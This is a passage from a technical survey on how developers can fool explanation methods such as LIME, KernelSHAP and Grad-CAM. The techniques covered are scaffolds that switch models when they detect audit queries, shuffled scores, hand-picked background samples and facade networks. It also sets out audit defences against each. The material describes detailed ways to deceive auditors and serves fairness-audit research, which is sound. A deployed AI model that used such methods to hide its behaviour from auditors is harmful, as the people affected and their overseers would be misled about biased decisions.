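The auditor chooses the explanation method and its settings, and may not tell the developer which. Some settings make little difference to a scaffold. Asking LIME for more copies gives a steadier estimate of the same false explanation, because the detector judges each copy separately. Changing how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance doesn't alter the copies, although a steeper fall gives more influence to those most like the real record.

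Other settings change the queries, and these matter more. Slack and colleagues ran LIME without its option to sort numerical columns into ranges, so their detectors learned to recognise plain random noise. An auditor who switched that option on would send different queries. With KernelSHAP, the auditor can choose the background data. The original experiments summarised the training data by ten cluster centres, which are averages of similar records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that a centre may not be a realistic record. Background records taken directly from the data would at least be realistic on their own, so a detector might recognise fewer of the queries.

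Replacing the sampler can defeat a detector that has not been trained for the new one. When Saito and colleagues gave LIME a generator of realistic records, it ranked race first for 99.7% of COMPAS defendants, but for only 2.2% of cases in Communities and Crime.

The method of estimating Shapley values also matters. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested scaffolds against IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values without fitting a linear model. It replaces some of a person's feature values with others from the data and averages the resulting changes in the model's output. IME was the hardest of the three methods to mislead, even with its ordinary queries, so a method can use Shapley values without being as easy to mislead as KernelSHAP.

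The scaffolds that Slack and colleagues built to mislead either LIME or KernelSHAP were much less effective against the other method, probably because the two kinds of query have different flaws. A detector trained on LIME's noise can learn to identify queries by impossible values, such as fractions of a conviction, which KernelSHAP's mixtures may not contain. A detector trained on those mixtures learns which combinations of values are unusual, but its training data includes no random noise.

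This is a limitation for a developer who doesn't know which method the auditor will use, as Carmichael and Scheirer assume in their version of the scenario. He could train one detector on both kinds of query, but the task would be harder, and every additional real record that the detector mislabels would reduce fidelity. He could also check for thousands of near-copies of one application arriving within a few seconds, which would be suspicious even if each looked realistic, but the published scaffolds don't use this information.

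### How realistic the biased models are

The biased models in these experiments are deliberately extreme. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja report that 81.4% of the COMPAS defendants belong to the high-risk class and 51.4% are African American, so a model that labels all the African American defendants, and no one else, as high risk must be wrong about at least 30% of people. Labelling everyone as high risk would be wrong about only 18.6%. No court would have a reason to buy the biased model, and an auditor could discover the bias without attributions by comparing the decisions for each racial group.

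The surrogates are artificial too. An explanation that gives a meaningless random column as the main reason for every decision would puzzle any auditor. The German Credit surrogate, loan payments relative to income, is more believable because a lender might well consider it. LIME ranked it first in 91% of cases.

In practice, a developer would probably want to hide a smaller bias in a model that also uses legitimate features. The surrogate could be the same model without the protected feature. This bias might be easier to disguise in some ways, because the two models would agree about most people and the detector's mistakes would change fewer decisions. But the original experiments don't test this case, and success would be harder to measure because a moderately biased model has no single correct ranking of its features.

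Models that weren't built to mislead can also behave differently on real and artificial inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the picture, although the tumour is still visible. The classifier had not learned from pictures with missing pieces, and LIME or KernelSHAP would build their scores from its wrong answers. Scaffolds are designed to exploit the same weakness, but because it can also arise by accident, an auditor can't conclude that a developer is dishonest just because a model behaves strangely on altered records.

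## Changing Shapley values without recognising queries

A scaffolded classifier works only if the explainer's queries look different from real records, so an explainer that sent only realistic queries would defeat it. But Shapley values can mislead for other reasons. They are computed from averages over many outputs, and an average doesn't show which output belongs to which person. They also compare each person with background records that somebody has to choose.

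### Reordering the scores of a group

Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, consider a broker who hosts and sells access to someone else's model without having its training data or weights. The broker uses the model to score a list of applicants, then reassigns the same scores among them to favour men. This requires knowing only each applicant's gender and whether a high score is good or bad.

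Suppose the model scores four job applicants by a test result and ignores gender. Under the "swapping" rule, the broker goes down the ranking once, and whenever a woman is directly above a man, he exchanges their scores. Under "dominance", he gives the highest scores to the men and the rest to the women, keeping the original order within each group.

| Applicant | Model's score | After swapping | After dominance |
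|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Ben | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Carla | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| David | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Dominance lowers the women's average from 80 to 65 and raises the men's from 70 to 85. The original model here doesn't use gender, and the reordering creates the bias. In the earlier cases, the developers started with a biased model and disguised it.

### Why one person's explanation can miss it

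According to the documentation of SHAP, the library that includes KernelSHAP, the explainer sends the model whole tables of records and averages the outputs. It needs four of these averages to explain Anna's score with the four applicants as background. The broker applies dominance to every list he receives.

| Features kept from Anna | Records in the list | Scores returned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
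| None | The four applicants | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 |
| Gender | Four women with the four test results | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 |
| Test result | Two women and two men, all with Anna's result | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 |
| Both | Four copies of Anna | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 |

Gender's Shapley value is ½(75 − 75) + ½(90 − 90) = 0, and the test result's is 15. The reordering changes only the first list, where it moves scores between people without changing their average.

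The general proof uses the same idea. Let v(S) be the average output when the explainer keeps the features in S. Reordering the outputs leaves their sum unchanged, so v(S) is the same as for the original model. That model ignores the protected feature p, so v(S ∪ {p}) − v(S) = 0 for every S, and the Shapley value of p is zero. Yuan and Dasgupta conclude that exact Shapley values can never detect the reordering.

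The proof assumes that each list reaches the broker complete and separate from the others. It also changes what the Shapley value explains. Anna's two Shapley values add up to 15, which takes her from the average of 75 to 90, but she received 70. They correctly explain a score that the broker took away from her. If Anna's recorded gender changed while the other three applicants stayed the same, her score would rise from 70 to 90. A Shapley value would show this effect if the explainer varied her record inside the real group, but the usual calculation replaces the group with altered copies of one person.

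### What practical estimators notice

The change does show up in Linear SHAP, a shortcut that treats the model as linear and the features as independent. Yuan and Dasgupta show that the other features keep their original contributions, so the protected feature gets the rest of the person's actual score. This is the score after reordering minus the score before, or 70 − 90 = −20 for Anna.

SHAP's default estimator can also detect the manipulation, though less predictably. This may be because, according to the documentation, SHAP can save time by reusing an output when a background record already has the same value as the person being explained. In Anna's case, the explainer would reuse the reordered scores of 70 and 60 for the two women and send only Ben and David to the model again, now marked as women. With no men in this shorter list, they get 80 and 60. The average falls from 75 to 67.5,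 so gender gets a nonzero score.

Yuan and Dasgupta compared the estimators on 500 records of applicants to graduate school. The original score combined two test results and a university rating, and research experience served as the protected feature. After one pass of swapping, the default estimator and LIME gave research experience an attribution near zero, but linear SHAP did not. When more aggressive rules distorted the ranking further, all three gave research experience more weight, and LIME gave it the most. This makes sense because LIME's regression uses each altered copy's own output, so higher scores for copies with research experience affect the result.

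Yuan and Dasgupta also tested a rule called "mixing", which assigns the scores from the top down by tossing a coin. In the version with men and women, heads gives the score to the next man, and tails gives it to whichever of the next man and the next woman had the higher original score. Under this published rule, even a fair coin favours men, who get half the scores outright and compete with women for the rest. Yuan and Dasgupta treat a fair coin as unbiased, and credit LIME with stability because it gave research experience almost no weight in that case, while both versions of SHAP gave it a significant score. If the experiment followed the published rule, SHAP correctly showed a bias that LIME missed.

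On the German Credit dataset, the original score used only loan payments as a percentage of income, and SHAP ranked that feature first for every applicant. Yuan and Dasgupta then applied dominance by gender, either to the whole ranking or only to the top 15%.

| Part of the ranking reordered | Gender ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67.1% | 7.4% | 13.4% |
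| Top 15% | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.7% |

Despite the theorem, SHAP exposed the full reordering for two thirds of the applicants. Most of the explanations in the second row are correct, so they are not evidence of a better disguise. The broker changed the scores of at most 15% of applicants, and gender had no effect on the rest. The bias could still matter a great deal if the lender approves only the top of the list.

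Another experiment simulated an audit of a diabetes model, using records of 520 patients. The audit rejected a model if a protected feature was among SHAP's ten highest or scored above 0.05, or if a fairness measure worsened by more than 0.5. Three of the reordering schemes passed. The fairness limit was lenient, because it let the gap between two groups' rates of good outcomes widen by 50 percentage points.

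The broker's trick relies on the model scoring people in groups. If an explainer sends one record at a time, the broker has no scores to reorder and would have to remember earlier records and adjust later scores to match. A simple consistency check could also expose him, because Anna would get 90 alone and 70 in the group. Yuan and Dasgupta point out that such checks are less useful for systems that rank people, where a result can legitimately depend on who else is on the list.

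Reordering by dominance creates an obvious gap between men and women. However, *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that manipulated outputs can leave a protected feature with a SHAP score near zero while some fairness measures move towards their ideal values. Other fairness measures worsened in some of the paper's tests.

### Choosing the background records

A company can also lower a protected feature's Shapley value without changing the model or its outputs. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) describe an auditor who has already found that a model favours one group. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features. For a job carrying heavy objects, for example, a model might hire more men because it considers height and muscle mass, without using sex directly.

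To check this, the auditor divides the gap among the features. She takes people from the disadvantaged group, computes their Shapley values with people from the advantaged group as background, and averages over all pairs. The scores add up to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. A large score for sex would mean that the model uses it directly.

She can query the model and has its outputs for everyone in the company's data, but the company gives her full records for only a small sample of each group, for privacy reasons. Small backgrounds are normal anyway, since SHAP reduces larger ones to 100 records by default. The company chooses the first sample honestly and manipulates the second.

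Suppose a lender's model gives 0.8 to everyone with a degree and to men without one, but 0.4 to women without one. Compare a woman without a degree with two men who both score 0.8:

| Man in the background | Score for gender | Score for degree |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | −0.4 | 0 |
| Degree | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If half the men have degrees, a representative background of men gives gender a Shapley value of −0.3. A background of only men with degrees changes that value to −0.2, and the degree then appears to explain half the gap. The model outputs 0.8 for every man, so an auditor who compares only the outputs sees no difference between the two backgrounds.

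For a real dataset, the company first calculates φⱼ, the protected feature's average score when record j is the only background. It then chooses weights ωⱼ, which add up to 1, to minimise

β Σⱼ ωⱼφⱼ + λW

where β is 1 or −1, whichever makes the original sum positive. W is the Wasserstein distance between the original and reweighted outputs, meaning the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. A small λ allows a larger change in the protected feature's score but makes the sample easier to detect. The company tries several values, draws 100 trial samples for each and keeps the most effective setting that the auditor's tests would flag less than 10% of the time.

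### Effect sizes and the tests passed

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with 200 records per sample.

| Dataset | Records | Protected feature | Median reduction in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | 41,175 | Age | About 90% |
| Adult | 48,842 | Gender | About 50% |
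| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | White share of the population | About 50% |

In one example from Adult, gender went from the most negative score to the sixth. Results varied between models, and the best attacks on Adult and Communities and Crime reached about 90%. The company was less successful at hiding gender, marital status and relationship together on Adult. Two of the three scores shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

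The auditor checked each sample with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the distributions of outputs, and a Wald test, which compares the average output with that of the whole group. She consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The tests wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 5.0% of honest samples, within the intended maximum of 5%.

Passing these tests is less impressive than it sounds, because the company knew them in advance and selected its sampling weights to pass. The tests also allow large differences between samples. With 200 records and the strict threshold needed when running several tests at once, the share of people below a given output can differ by roughly 16 percentage points between two samples before the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects one. Neither test uses the other columns, so neither would detect a background in which every man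 has a degree.

Better tests help, but they don't always catch a hand-picked sample. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied samples picked to improve a fairness measure rather than an attribution. The measure was the disparate impact ratio, which regulators often require to be at least 0.8. They gave the supervising authority the full dataset and seven tests, some of which included the other features. On Adult, the true ratio was 0.30. The best sample that passed every test reached 0.54 with 10% of the records, but only 0.42 with 20%. On census data about income, however, the company could raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.84 even with a 20% sample. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to require large samples and not to let the company choose them.

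A company that cannot choose the sample may still be able to choose how to record its columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and grouped age into 12 ranges. For one person in their census data, age fell from first to fifth in importance. They note that an auditor may prohibit biased sampling as an explicit manipulation, but that an honest analyst might also group ages.

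### What changing the model adds

Unlike the KernelSHAP scaffolds, biased sampling doesn't reduce fidelity, because every decision stays the same. The Shapley values are correct for the background the company supplied, but they mislead the auditor because she believes this background represents the whole group. If she draws her own random sample, the protected feature's score returns to roughly its true value. A scaffold or a fine-tuned network can still mislead her on records she chose herself.

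Changing the model also gives a developer more control over the false explanation than biased sampling does. With biased sampling, the protected feature's score is a weighted average of the scores that real background records produce, so it can't fall outside their range. If a model gives every man the same bonus regardless of his other features, every man in the background produces the same score for gender, and the company gains nothing by choosing among them. Slack and colleagues' scaffold usually kept race from ranking as the most important feature in a COMPAS model that decided by race alone, where choosing the background would not have helped either.

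## How manipulation can be detected

An auditor's ability to detect manipulation depends on what she has access to. At a minimum, she has real records and the model's decision on each one. European regulators may often have little more. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives them the datasets behind a high-risk system but normally not the right to send it new inputs. Other auditors can query the model freely, inspect its weights or compare it with an earlier version.

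### Comparing outcomes between groups

The simplest check is to compare how often the model gives each group the favourable label, which requires no explanation method. The biased COMPAS model of Slack and colleagues labels every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The favourable label therefore goes to 0% of one group and 100% of the other, a ratio of 0, far below the usual minimum of 0.8. A scaffold can't hide this, because it is designed to leave the decisions about real people unchanged. The KernelSHAP scaffold changed 9% of the COMPAS predictions, but if those changes fell evenly on both groups, they would raise the ratio only to about 0.1.

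The same comparison exposes the loan model with the redundant tax column, which approves every man and no woman even when its attributions look harmless. A smaller bias takes more records to establish. If a lender approves 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of approval rates is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. With 10,000 applicants in each group, it would run from 0.78 to 0.83.

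Comparing outcome rates between two groups does not show why the rates differ. The income network that Begley and colleagues retrained to ignore sex still had a large gap between men and women, while another of their networks used sex to close the gap. The comparison can therefore detect unequal outcomes but not false attributions. It is also of little use for models that do not classify people, such as one that distinguishes elephants from fire trucks.

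Detection also depends on whether the auditor sees decisions from the model that customers use. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that gives its auditor a separate query interface. The company can connect a fair model to this interface and keep using the biased one for its customers. It doesn't have to recognise off-manifold queries, since every query to the interface comes from the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor can't detect the substitution from this interface alone, however many queries she sends. Whatever records she submits, the company can return consistent answers that meet the fairness threshold, unless no possible answers would meet it.

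An auditor needs a second source of data that the company doesn't control, such as decisions collected from its public website. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok provided through its official interface and what the public saw.

Two sources rarely match perfectly even when the company is honest. For example, the website may show a person's name but not their gender, so the auditor has to guess gender from the name. If the matching is right with probability p and the company alters a share γ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is

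γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

If the auditor's guesses have accuracy p = 0.942, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches on average in 127 comparisons, and would exceed 12 less than 5% of the time. A company that altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. In an experiment on the Adult dataset with a name-based guess of this accuracy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation using 127 comparisons out of a total budget of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate p from independent data. If the company supplies the estimate, it can understate p so that mismatches caused by manipulation look like ordinary errors.

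### Explaining a model from its past decisions

Rule of Thumb, the explanation method that Rawal and colleagues introduced in August 2026, computes attributions without sending the model any new inputs. It fits a single simple model that predicts the decisions from the records:

C(x) ≈ F(Σ_{j∈J} fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

C(x) is the decision on record x, F is the logistic function, G is a constant, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the attribution of feature j, and J is a random subset of the features. J keeps changing during training, so each fⱼ has to be informative even when other features are missing. A scaffold has nothing to detect here, because every record is real and the biased model has already made the decisions on nearly all of them.

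Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the scaffolds of Slack and colleagues, five aimed at LIME and five at KernelSHAP. The table shows how often each method ranked the protected feature first. Each Rule of Thumb column covers the same scaffolds as the column to its left.

| Dataset | Irrelevant features | LIME | Rule of Thumb | KernelSHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | One | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
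| COMPAS | Two | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
| German Credit | One | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | One | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime | Two | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

When Rule of Thumb failed on Communities and Crime, it ranked another real column first, never the irrelevant feature the scaffold promoted.

This result is impressive, but the test was easy because each biased model used a single column, so a table of outcomes by race or gender would have revealed the bias just as well. Rule of Thumb measures how well a feature *predicts* the decision, not whether the model uses it. It can score features that the model never received. In an experiment on screening CVs, Rawal and colleagues included race, gender and political orientation in the explanation, although the language model had seen only the CV summaries. For the bank that approves everyone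 with a full-time job, gender would get some of the credit whenever the job column is missing from J, because more men than women have such jobs. So a high score for gender is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses gender.

An auditor without query access can also train an imitation of the model on its past decisions and run SHAP on the imitation. The Markup, a news organisation, did this to investigate how Amazon ranks products. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five imitations whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 72%. In all five, the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, but the importance of the other features varied. A company could therefore dismiss an unwelcome finding as a quirk of the imitation.

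### Changing only the protected feature

An auditor who can send a few queries can change the race or gender in a real record and see whether the decision changes. This test detects a network whose output is flat at both recorded values of gender but rises between them, which input gradients would miss. It also detects the loan model with the tax column. It misses the version that moves the discrimination to the applicant's title unless the auditor changes title and gender together, because changing gender alone has no effect.

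A scaffold could evade this check if its detector classified the edited record as unrealistic and sent it to the surrogate. That seems unlikely for a detector aimed at LIME. It was trained to recognise records with noise in every column, and the edited record differs in only one column, where the new value is also an ordinary one. A detector aimed at KernelSHAP is more likely to make this mistake, because some of the altered copies in its training data differ from a real record in race alone. But Slack and colleagues labelled a copy as real if it matched a record already in the data. An edited record is most likely to have such a match if it describes a common profile, such as a young defendant with no prior convictions.

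The more closely the protected feature is tied to other columns, the less realistic the edited record looks. For example, if sex is changed to female but the relationship column still says "husband", the contradiction is easy to spot. In the Communities and Crime dataset, raising a town's white population from 20% to 90% without lowering the shares of other groups gives a total above 100%.

Even a perfect detector doesn't make the scaffold safe. Suppose a lender approves minority applicants with a credit score of at least 700 and everyone else with at least 600, while the surrogate requires 650 from everyone. The auditor edits four records, and the detector sends all of them to the surrogate:

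| Applicant | Real decision | Decision after changing race | Bias visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, 620 | Deny | Deny | No |
| Majority, 620 | Approve | Deny | Yes |
| Minority, 680 | Deny | Approve | Yes |
| Majority, 680 | Approve | Approve | No |

The surrogate ignores race, so it gives the same output for everyone with a score of 620. The biased model gives two different outputs depending on race, and the surrogate's must conflict with one of them, so an auditor who tests people from both groups will find the bias wherever the surrogate's threshold lies. The developer could build a surrogate that uses race in reverse, but it would also handle LIME's queries, and LIME would then rate race as important. The developer would need another detector to tell edited records from LIME's copies.

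The auditor can also test the explanation by changing the feature it names. In the COMPAS experiments, the scaffold made LIME attribute decisions to a random column. Changing the value in that column leaves a record as realistic as before, so the detector should label it as real. The biased model then gives the same decision, which contradicts the explanation. Slack and colleagues don't report either check, so we can only predict that the checks would work against real scaffolds.

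### Conditional anomaly detection

An auditor with unlimited queries can look for signs that the model switches between two rules. Carmichael and Scheirer designed a test that checks whether the model's output for an input is consistent with its outputs for similar real records. This is conditional anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that are unusual for their inputs rather than unusual in general.

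The auditor first collects real records and the model's decision on each one. To score a new input, she finds its 15 nearest neighbours among these records. Some of them received the same decision as the new input and some the opposite one. If d_same and d_other are the distances to the farthest neighbour of each kind, the score is

d_other / (d_other + d_same)

With d_same = 1 and d_other = 3, the score is 0.75. The score is 1 if all the neighbours received the same decision as the input, and 0 if none did.

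She then scores held-out real records and the altered copies that LIME or KernelSHAP makes of them. If the model applies one rule to everything, the two sets should score similarly. In a scaffold, the surrogate handles most of the copies, and its outputs often conflict with the biased model's decisions on nearby real records, which lowers the copies' scores. Carmichael and Scheirer measure the difference as the area between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, this area equals the average score of the real records minus the average score of the copies. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the test flags the model.

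They tried the test on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues, with these differences:

| Dataset | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | KernelSHAP, no scaffold | KernelSHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every KernelSHAP scaffold without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did.

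The LIME result is therefore fragile. Over ten trials, the figures for COMPAS without a scaffold and Communities and Crime with a scaffold each had a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the gap between them. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the thresholds that worked by looking at these same results, whereas an auditor has to choose one in advance for a new dataset. The gap between scaffolded and unscaffolded models was usually wider within each dataset, but an auditor can't use that gap without an unscaffolded version for comparison.

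KernelSHAP was easier to protect than LIME because its perturbed copies stay closer to real records. A model without a scaffold gives these copies outputs close to those for the nearest real records, so the difference between them is near zero. LIME's copies are so unlike real data that even a model without a scaffold often gives them different outputs from the nearest real records, which looks a little like the effect of a scaffold.

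The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding altered copies with low scores and generating new ones until she has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the repair with a rank correlation between the explanation and the features the model used. For LIME on COMPAS with two irrelevant features, the correlation was 0.31 without a scaffold, 0.10 with one and 0.31 after the repair. The repair was less successful for LIME on Communities and Crime with one irrelevant feature, where the protected feature often rose to second place but not to first.

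Some explainers are designed to avoid the problem by sending more realistic queries from the start. Carmichael and Scheirer describe several that reduce the effect of scaffolds, but these have limitations. For example, CLIME, a variant of LIME, needs discrete data and rules written by someone who knows the subject.

### What the anomaly test misses

The test needs real records that the auditor has collected herself, and these can be expensive or hard to get. It also needs many queries, which may cost money or alert the company. On COMPAS, however, the test result became stable with about 1,000 altered copies, a small fraction of the millions needed to explain the whole test set. The scoring worked almost as well with only 10% of the data.

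Carmichael and Scheirer also suggest mixing queries about many different people, so that a developer can't spot a run of near-copies of one record.

They did not test a scaffold that is active only some of the time, but they cite *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) as evidence that infrequent manipulation can be hard to detect. The anomaly test uses averages, which infrequent manipulation changes only slightly. With KernelSHAP on German Credit, a scaffold that was always active moved the difference from −0.05 to 0.12. If the developer used it for only a tenth of the people the auditor examined, the difference would be about −0.03, below every threshold that worked. The other nine tenths of the explanations would still reveal the bias, so this strategy makes sense only if the developer wants to hide how the model treats a few particular people.

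An anomaly isn't proof of dishonesty either, since honest models can also behave erratically on unrealistic inputs.

A clean result doesn't rule out manipulation by the developer either. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) found that a model trained to suppress an attribution left no anomaly for this kind of test to detect.

### Combining LIME and KernelSHAP

A scaffold built to fool either LIME or SHAP often fails to fool the other, which suggests using both. In SHLIME, Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They tested this on COMPAS with scaffolds of varying quality. The combined explanation's accuracy (presumably the share of defendants for whom race ranked first) stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score of the scaffold's detector reached about 0.75. It then declined gradually, whereas LIME alone fails abruptly.

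Multiplying the two methods' scores works well when the scaffold misleads only one of them. Suppose LIME gives race 0.05 and the irrelevant feature 0.95, while KernelSHAP correctly gives them 1 and 0. The products are 0.05 and 0, so race ranks first. But if KernelSHAP is also wrong and gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.01 and 0.76, which is more misleading than either method alone. In one COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, LIME's score for race fell from −0.42 to 0.0, so the product for race would be zero whatever its SHAP score.

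Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a detector against SHLIME, the combined method. They used detectors made for LIME or KernelSHAP separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well SHLIME would work against a developer who expected it.

Another problem is that Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1, but Shapley values can be negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two explanations side by side. If LIME attributes the predictions to a random column and KernelSHAP attributes them to race, the disagreement is a reason to run the other checks.

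### Comparing with an earlier version or with reference models

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can run the same real records through both and compare their predictions and attributions. If the predictions agree almost everywhere but the attributions differ greatly, she has good reason to suspect manipulation. This comparison would immediately expose the BERT sentiment classifier with the first-word facade, because its predictions barely changed while the first word became the highest-ranked in almost every review.

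A comparison of a model's attributions with those of an earlier version is harder to interpret when many predictions have also changed, as in the COMPAS networks of Dimanov and colleagues, because the new attributions may reflect a real change in which features the model uses. The comparison also requires a genuine earlier version from the developer, who could supply one already manipulated in the same way.

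If no earlier version exists, the auditor can train her own models for the same task and see whether their explanations resemble the suspect's. Schneider and colleagues investigated this kind of check for text classifiers whose Grad-CAM explanations they had altered. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, they used 35 networks as a reference group and tried two approaches:

- learning from examples labelled as genuine or manipulated, using how far each explanation agreed with those of the reference networks
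- checking, without labels, whether the suspect's explanations were as sufficient for reproducing its predictions as those of the reference networks

Schneider and colleagues report that the approach without labels can find inconsistencies with only basic knowledge of the model and no knowledge of the subject. Carmichael and Scheirer instead summarise the conclusion as being that detection is difficult without subject knowledge. Human judgement is no substitute, since the deceptive explanations fooled people in an experiment with 200 participants.

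Comparison with reference models can also mislead, because equally accurate models can rely on different features without being manipulated, as the imitations of Amazon's ranking did. A suspect model that differs from the reference models may therefore be unusual rather than manipulated.

### Deletion tests

An auditor can expose a false heatmap with a deletion test, like the one Heo and colleagues ran on DenseNet121, even without an earlier version of the model. If she also has the old heatmap, she can check whether the new model still depends on the pixels that heatmap highlighted.

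Deletion is less reliable against a scaffold. Replacing several columns of a record at once produces an off-manifold query, which the detector may send to the surrogate. If LIME has ranked the surrogate's feature as the most important, deleting it along with others can change the surrogate's output and seem to confirm the false explanation. It is safer to change one column at a time and keep the record realistic.

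### Looking inside the model

An auditor who can read the code can easily find a scaffold, because the program contains a detector and two separate models. She can then run the biased model directly. A fine-tuned network has no added parts, so she has to study its behaviour instead. She can remove some false patterns by projecting gradients onto the data manifold or, with less computation, by explaining the difference between logits, but adding noise to the weights doesn't help.

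Merging a language model with a facade should leave a trace in the weights, because the two networks exchange no information before the final layer. An auditor who traced the nonzero weights between neurons would find two unconnected groups below that layer. Shuffling the rows and columns, as Wang and colleagues suggest, wouldn't hide this, since it changes the order of the neurons but not their connections.

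Replacing the zeros with small random numbers would hide the manipulation better, because it connects the two groups. The auditor would then have to ignore all weights below some cutoff. The developer could use larger numbers, but these would let the facade interfere with the original network and might change its predictions.

If she finds two groups of neurons, she can switch each one off in turn. In "the film sparkles", removing the facade would barely change the margin, but "the" would lose almost all of its attribution. A group of neurons that controls the explanation and has almost no effect on the prediction would be hard to explain innocently. However, further training after the merger could mix the two networks until no cutoff separates them.

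## What the manipulations require and where they fail

The manipulations a developer can carry out depend on his access to the model and data, and an auditor's access likewise limits the checks she can run. The table compares the main cases and gives the effect on predictions as either accuracy lost, in percentage points, or the share of predictions that changed.

| Manipulation | What changes | Needs the weights? | Data needed | What he must know about the explainer | Cost | Other methods misled |
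|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same function added to every logit | Logits | No, only the logits | None | It explains a single logit | None | Potentially any that explains a single logit |
| Loan score with a redundant column | Weights of the score | Yes | A relation between columns | Nothing specific | None if the relation is exact | Integrated Gradients, LRP and KernelSHAP, by calculation |
| Networks that show "42" | All weights | Yes | Training images | Its formula | 0.01–0.94 points | One network misled three gradient methods |
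| Fine-tuned ImageNet networks | All weights | Yes | Training images | Its formula | 0.2–3.1 points | Often Grad-CAM after training against LRP, rarely the reverse |
| VGG-16 with an added feature map | Architecture and some weights | Yes | None | It is Grad-CAM | None | None shown |
| Gradient penalty on a protected feature | All weights | Yes | Training records | It responds to the input gradient | 2.2–5.8 points, 7–19% of predictions | Five, including Integrated Gradients and LIME |
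| BERT with a facade | A second network | Yes | Text, possibly from another task | It uses gradients | Up to 3.6 points, 1–2% of predictions on two tasks | SmoothGrad |
| Penalty on attention | All weights | Yes | Training text | It uses attention weights | Up to 0.6 points for BERT, 22.3 for simpler networks | None reported |
| Scaffold against LIME | Which model answers | No | A sample of records | How it alters records | 0% of predictions | Not KernelSHAP |
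| Scaffold against KernelSHAP | Which model answers | No | A sample of records | How it alters records | 9–25% of predictions | LIME, with varying success |
| Reordered scores | Scores returned for a list | No | Each person's protected feature | It sends whole lists | Changes scores on purpose | LIME, if the reordering is mild |
| Biased background sample | Audit data only | No | Full records | It uses Shapley values | None | None shown |

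### What the developer needs

Fine-tuning has the most requirements. The developer needs the model's weights, training data and a differentiable attribution formula. When the attributions are input gradients, differentiating them requires second derivatives. ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, so its second derivative is zero there and can't guide training. Noppel and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during training and restored it for the evaluation. A random forest has no useful gradients, so a developer can't fine-tune it this way but can build a scaffold around it.

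Fine-tuning can also go wrong. Dimanov and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent was much more likely than the Adam optimiser to produce a network that gave everyone the same output. Heo and colleagues did not train against gradient heatmaps from the late layers of their ImageNet networks because these heatmaps were too noisy.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained each facade in under two hours on Tesla K80 graphics cards.

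A scaffold requires much less access. The developer only has to run the biased model, so he could rent one from someone else. To train the detector, he needs a sample of realistic records but not the correct answers for them.

The attacker also has to guess how the explainer will alter records, but the guess can be rough. Slack and colleagues changed the settings of both explainers on COMPAS after building their scaffolds. For LIME, they varied the kernel width, which controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original. The default is 0.75√M for M features, and the scaffolds worked equally well at every width they tried from 0.15√M to 0.95√M. Changing the distance measure had no effect either.

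For KernelSHAP, the detectors were trained to recognise mixtures of real records with ten cluster centres, and they were just as effective when the explainer used five or fifteen. A background of all zeros made the deception more effective, perhaps because mixtures of real values and zeros are even easier to recognise.

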